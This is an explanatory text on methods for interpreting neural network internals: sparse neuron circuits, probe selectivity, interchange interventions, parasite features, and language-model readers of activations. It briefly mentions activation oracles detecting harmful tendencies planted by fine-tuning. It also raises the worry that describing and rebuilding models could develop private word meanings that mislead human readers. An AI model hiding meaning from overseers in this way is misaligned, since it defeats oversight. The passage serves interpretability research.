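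Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated this kind of comparison on Llama 3.1 8B. They chose a set of neurons, held everything else at its average value and measured how much of the preference for the correct verb survived. They also did the reverse, to check that removing the chosen neurons destroyed the preference. About 200 neurons nearly passed both tests, which is about as few as they needed with the dictionary features they tried.

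Two changes account for the difference. Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output after its second matrix, where individual coordinates have no special status. Arora and colleagues used the nonlinear function's direct output instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A more accurate way of estimating each neuron's importance removed the rest of the difference. Arora and colleagues also traced how the model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin, found small groups of neurons for each step, and changed the answer by altering those neurons.

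A small circuit can still be hard to interpret. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, neurons scored well below both types of transcoder on two interpretability measures that rely on a language model, even after weak activations were set to zero. Verb agreement is also a narrow task. Neurons are useful for following a concept through the network because they have no reconstruction error and do not change when a dictionary is retrained. But each neuron belongs to a single layer, so researchers still have to decide which neurons in different layers carry the same concept.

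## What probes, interventions and trained readers can prove

The layer at which a format appears depends on which reader the researcher chooses. The small XOR network is a simple example. The table gives the usable information about the XOR, in bits, for a linear reader and for a reader with its own hidden layer of ReLUs.

| Reader | Raw input bits | Hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 1 |
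| One hidden layer | 1 | 1 |

Someone using linear probes would conclude that the XOR appears at the hidden layer, while someone using small networks as probes would find it already in the input and conclude that the layer did nothing. Both measurements are right, and the Othello probes gave conflicting results about the board for the same reason.

A transformer contains several kinds of reader. An attention head copies a linear function of the residual stream, so it needs the information in a linear format. The next MLP has a hidden layer and can use formats that a head cannot. The remaining layers together are a far stronger reader than either. A concept can therefore become available to an MLP several layers before a head can use it, so the layer at which it appears depends on the reader.

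### Probes that learn the task themselves

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for probes that are strong enough to learn a task on their own. To check a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" is always a 3 and "run" always a 7, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The labels played no part in the network's training, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word goes with which label. Hewitt and Liang called this a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 97% on real labels and 95% on random ones, its selectivity is only 2 percentage points, and its high accuracy on the real task shows very little about the network.

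They found that the probes researchers commonly used were not selective. They also found that probes identified parts of speech slightly better from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, than from its second, but that probes on the second layer were much more selective. The best layer therefore depended on whether probes were scored on accuracy or selectivity, even when the reader stayed the same.

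The same check explains the bottom row of the XOR table. Four input pairs allow 16 different yes-or-no labellings. A reader with a large enough hidden layer can learn all 16 from the raw bits, so its success on XOR is no evidence about the network. A linear reader can learn every labelling from the raw bits except XOR and its opposite, so its success on XOR after the network's hidden layer is evidence that the layer put XOR into a form a linear reader can use.

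Other researchers suggested plotting a probe's accuracy against its complexity, or measuring how many bits it takes to describe a probe together with its errors. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, conclude that this debate was never settled.

Even a perfectly selective probe cannot show that the network uses what the probe finds. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a working language model gains one neuron with no outgoing weights. The neuron is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. A linear probe can read gender from this neuron without error, yet the model gives the same output as before on every input. Real models don't contain neurons like this, but they contain directions that separate inputs by a property the model ignores in the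 task at hand.

### Interchange interventions

To show that a network uses a piece of information, a researcher has to intervene, and the most systematic way to do so starts from an explicit algorithm. A good example is a task psychologists give to children and animals, in which the player sees two pairs of objects and answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. Two diamonds and two smiling faces get a "yes", but two diamonds with a smile and a frown get a "no" because only the diamonds match.

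A natural algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair matches (B₂), then answers whether B₁ equals B₂. To test whether a network works this way, the researcher picks a base input, such as the diamonds with a smile and a frown, and a source input whose faces match. If the algorithm ran on the base but took B₂ from the source, its answer would change from "no" to "yes". The researcher runs the network on the base, replaces the part of its activation that should hold B₂ with the same part from its run on the source, and checks whether its output also changes to "yes". This is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching plus an algorithm that predicts the result of every swap. The share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

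The part of the activation that holds B₂ is hard to find because a variable rarely has dedicated neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map φ, an invertible function that expresses the activation in new coordinates. They apply φ to both activations, copy the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, and convert the result back with φ⁻¹.

For example, a 45-degree rotation in two dimensions gives new coordinates proportional to h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂. If the base is (3, 1) and the source is (0, 2), swapping only the sum gives (2, 0). This has the source's sum and the base's difference, although both original coordinates have changed.

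Distributed alignment search, the standard method, trains the map until the network's output after each swap matches the algorithm's. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes an earlier search of this kind on a small network that had learned the pairs task. No grouping of whole neurons matched the two-step algorithm, but a rotation was enough to reveal it.

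### Any algorithm fits any network

Nothing in the definition requires φ to be a rotation. Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would make the rest of the network give it.
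- The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with room to spare in each layer.
- The network gets the task right.

Language models come close to meeting the first four conditions. The least obvious is that different inputs produce different activations, which Sutter and colleagues proved for transformers with random weights. Nikolaou and colleagues then showed that training preserves this property.

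The proof builds the map layer by layer. Each activation comes from only one input, so φ can give it a unique code number and write such a code into every coordinate. There are enough codes because the real numbers are uncountable and the inputs are countable. Any single coordinate then determines the whole input, and therefore the value of B₂ or of any variable in any other algorithm.

A swap then combines one coordinate from the source with the others from the base. Normal inputs do not produce most of these mixtures, so the map's designer can choose where φ⁻¹ sends them. The codes in a mixture determine the answer the algorithm would give after the swap. The designer has φ⁻¹ send the mixture to an unused activation that makes the network give that answer, and there are always enough unused activations to keep the map invertible.

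The network contributes very little to this match. The map contains the algorithm's answer for every possible swap, like a lookup table, and uses the network only to turn an activation into the chosen output.

The XOR network shows why the assumption that different inputs produce different activations matters. Its hidden layer gives (0,1) and (1,0) the same code. If the network used an algorithm that stores the first bit there and combines it with the second bit afterwards, then with (0,0) as the base, swapping in the stored bit from (1,0) should change the answer to 1, and swapping in the stored bit from (0,1) should leave it at 0. The two sources have identical activations, so no map can produce both results. Losing information can rule out an algorithm in this way, but transformers lose hardly any information.

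### What trained maps found in untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, from rotations to invertible neural networks with several layers.

The first experiment used the pairs task. With linear maps, the accuracy of the two-step algorithm fell substantially at the network's third layer, which would normally suggest that the variables are no longer present in a usable form. With a nonlinear map, accuracy was nearly perfect at all three layers. The results of interventions therefore depend on the choice of reader as much as those of probes do. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still reached more than 80% accuracy.

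Every map stayed at around 50% accuracy on one algorithm, which copies the first object and leaves all the comparisons to the last step. A map could fit this algorithm almost perfectly on 1,000 training examples but not on the full training set, so the maps were probably too small to represent the very complicated function that the proof describes.

The language task was to finish a short story about two people. After a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango, "Kristi gave it to" should be followed by "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. The researchers tested it on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With a nonlinear map, intervention accuracy was 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. These models cannot do the task, so the theorem's last assumption was not met.

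They then followed the largest of these models through training. It began to get the task right at about step 3,000. A map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including the one with random weights, so its score was no evidence of learning. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. The linear map came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own.

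The most flexible maps could always control the output, so the informative result is that simpler and simpler maps could do so as training went on. Training had changed the format of the relevant information, and the researchers could see this only because they compared several families of reader.

Researchers must choose which maps to allow, a problem that Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. Those who allow only linear maps will miss formats that are not linear, while those who allow any map will find whatever algorithm they look for. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot formally justify choosing linear maps here, although the linear map's progress seems to support that choice. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned some of the task itself.

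### Generalisation as a test

An appendix to the same paper contains part of an answer. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but used the same names as the training sentences. When the researchers tested with different names, they could not find a map that worked for the untrained model. For the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear one fairly good. The untrained model's perfect score had depended, like a lookup table, on names the map had already seen.

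Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but do not think it makes the method uninformative. They relate it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that far too many physical systems would count as running a program under a loose definition of running one. Geiger and colleagues respond by distinguishing implementing an algorithm from being explained by it. A match under any map at all still shows how someone could control the network, but a good explanation must also predict what the system will do in untested cases.

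A child who uses the two-step algorithm to solve the pairs task with shapes and faces should also solve it with arrows pointing up and down, as long as the child can tell up from down. A map fitted to shapes and faces gives no basis for the same prediction about a network unless the network sends the arrows to the same B₂. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle altered versions of a task, such as one with a price in a different currency.

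They also require that a representation can be wrong. If B₂ is set to "same" for two different faces, and the network then gives the wrong answer, B₂ helps to explain the error. This suggests checking, without any intervention, whether the supposed variable has the wrong value on the inputs the network gets wrong.

The two groups disagree less about which maps to allow than their conclusions suggest. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to differ between systems and tasks, and neither group offers a general rule. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under interventions does not show where in the network each variable is represented, unless the researcher also assigns separate parts of the network to separate variables.

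### Effects through dormant pathways

Allowing only rotations rules out the lookup tables but not every false match. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda, 2024) describes a case where swapping a subspace changes the output through a pathway that normally does nothing.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, d and m. The value of d is −1 or +1 depending on some property of the input, but no later layer uses it. The output depends strongly on m, but m is 0 on every normal input. The activation is (−1, 0) on the base input and (1, 0) on the source input.

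| Direction swapped | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| d alone | (1, 0) | Unchanged |
| m alone | (−1, 0) | Unchanged |
| The diagonal between them | (0, 1) | Changed |

The diagonal swap turns a difference in d into a change in m. A search for the rotation with the largest effect will find this diagonal, and the researcher may conclude that the network uses the property to choose its output, even though it never does so in a normal run.

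Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including Geiger, a co-author of the original paper, replied in 2024 that a swap isn't flawed just because it changes directions that the rest of the network doesn't read. A network might write a variable along (1, 1) while the next layer reads only the first coordinate. A swap along (1, 1) would then also change the unread second coordinate, even though the network does store the variable along (1, 1).

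Swapping only the coordinate that the next layer reads distinguishes these two examples. In Wu's case, this swap still changes the output, because that coordinate varies with the property on normal inputs. In the table, swapping m alone has no effect on the output. The reply therefore shows that a result isn't necessarily an illusion just because some of the effect passes through unread directions. The original paper's point still holds that a successful swap doesn't prove a mechanism.

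### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* describes a broader version of the problem, in which both directions may be active in normal runs but are unrelated. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and the other steers the output. The paper proves that an invertible linear map can combine them into an apparent feature whenever the first direction separates the inputs widely enough relative to their spread. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

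The researchers tested this with a rule that no English speaker follows. They trained a map on Pythia 1B so that swapping the subject's gender, from "the man" to "the woman", would change the following verb from "is" to "are", and the map succeeded. Nobody would propose that the model uses such a rule, but the example shows how easily a map can create one.

Their other example is more worrying because the rule is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with about 99% accuracy, and it might do so by storing whether the ones digits carry. If it does, replacing the stored value for 27 + 64 with the one for 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work had found no rotation that does this. A slightly more flexible map, which also applies a linear transformation to two of the rotated coordinates, worked well.

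A simplified version shows how such a map can work. Let d be +1 for sums that carry and −1 for sums that do not. Let s be 0 on normal prompts, with the answer dropping by 10 when s is below −1 and rising by 10 when it is above 1. The map uses d and s − d as its coordinates. Swapping d while keeping s − d fixed gives

s′ = s_base + d_source − d_base

In the example above, s′ = 0 − 1 − 1 = −2, and 91 becomes 81. The reverse swap gives +2 and raises the answer by 10. If both sums carry, s stays at 0. The result of every swap matches the carrying algorithm, but in ordinary addition s is 0 for any d.

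The real model showed much the same pattern. When the researchers moved activations around in the two dimensions the map had found, the normal prompts all lay in a region where the answer did not change. Carrying and non-carrying sums separated along one diagonal, and the shifts of ±10 lay along the other. By contrast, when the researchers tested a genuine feature, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, the normal prompts already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs. Removing the two dimensions from Llama lowered its accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average.

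This is strong evidence that the model does not use these directions to add. It is not proof, because other parts of a network can sometimes take over when researchers remove one. The evidence also does not show whether Llama stores a carry in some nonlinear format.

Testing on new cases can catch a map that memorises, but not a parasite. The carry map scored well on sums it had not trained on, because the direction that separates carrying from non-carrying sums is real and applies to new numbers. To catch a parasite, a researcher has to check whether the direction that causes the effect also varies with the property on normal inputs.

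### Readers that answer in words

Language models can also act as readers. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In tests far from their training data, these oracles could report biographical facts and harmful tendencies that fine-tuning had put into a model, although the prompts did not contain this information and the oracles had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. The best oracles matched or beat existing methods that use a model's internals on all four practical tests, and matched or beat every other method on three of them.

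An oracle is a much more powerful reader than a probe, and it can use knowledge from its own training. If that training included text about Joe Montana, the oracle could answer "football" from Pythia 2.8B's vector after layer 1, before Pythia's MLPs have looked up the sport. The answer would be correct, but the oracle would have made the connection itself, much as a probe with a hidden layer can compute XOR itself in the earlier table.

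Tests that use facts invented for fine-tuning are better evidence than questions about famous people, because the oracle cannot have learned the invented facts in its own training. If a model learns that a made-up person is a dentist in Oslo and the oracle outputs "Oslo", the information came from the activation. These tests still do not show that the model would use the fact at that layer, and the oracle might combine two pieces of information that the model stores separately. A useful control is to give a copy of the oracle the prompt as text and ask the same question, since the activation has added nothing if the copy does equally well.

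Natural language autoencoders, a method from 2026, do not need labelled answers. One model describes an activation in text, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. A good reconstruction is evidence that the text carries much of the information in the activation, whereas a fluent answer from an oracle is not.

Even with reconstruction, the describing model may add inferences of its own. If a prompt mentions an animal that spins webs, it might write "spider" before the model under study has worked that out. The rebuilding model may do equally well with "spider" or "an animal that spins webs", since each implies the other. The two models could also come to use words in a private sense that helps reconstruction but misleads people. Paraphrasing the description before rebuilding the activation would test for this, because an ordinary description should still work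 when reworded. Researchers can test whether the model under study uses what the text describes by changing "spider" to "ant" in the description, rebuilding the activation, inserting it and checking whether the model's count of legs changes from 8 to 6. The Jacobian lens is linear, so it has much less room to make inferences of its own, but it can only produce single tokens.

### Testing a claimed change of format

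Each of these failures has a check that would have exposed it. Together they give a procedure for testing whether a network has changed the format of something it knows:

1. Fix the family of readers before looking at any results, and choose it to match the part of the network that should use the information. Add a stronger family for comparison. If the stronger readers succeed at every layer and the weaker ones only from layer 6, the format has changed. If neither succeeds before layer 6 at a given token, attention may simply have brought the information from another position.
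2. Compare layers by training a new reader from the same family at each one, including the input, with the same amount of data. Use a control task with random labels to measure memorisation, and test on new names or categories as well as new sentences.
3. Repeat everything on a network with the same architecture and random weights. Probes, dictionaries and searches for circuits can all give plausible results on such networks, so only the difference between the trained and untrained network is evidence of learning. If the claim is about a change during training, compare checkpoints too, and use simple maps, because the most flexible ones may score the same throughout.
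4. Intervene, and write down beforehand which output each swap should produce. Check that the new activation resembles those of normal inputs, and that the direction causing the effect varies with the property when nobody intervenes. Then remove the direction. If performance hardly falls, look for a backup route before concluding that the network does not use it.
5. Make the same intervention in a second task without retraining the map, since a retrained map could find a new pair of unrelated directions. The swap of Spanish for French in Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, identified several users of one representation and a process, writing Spanish, that does not depend on it.
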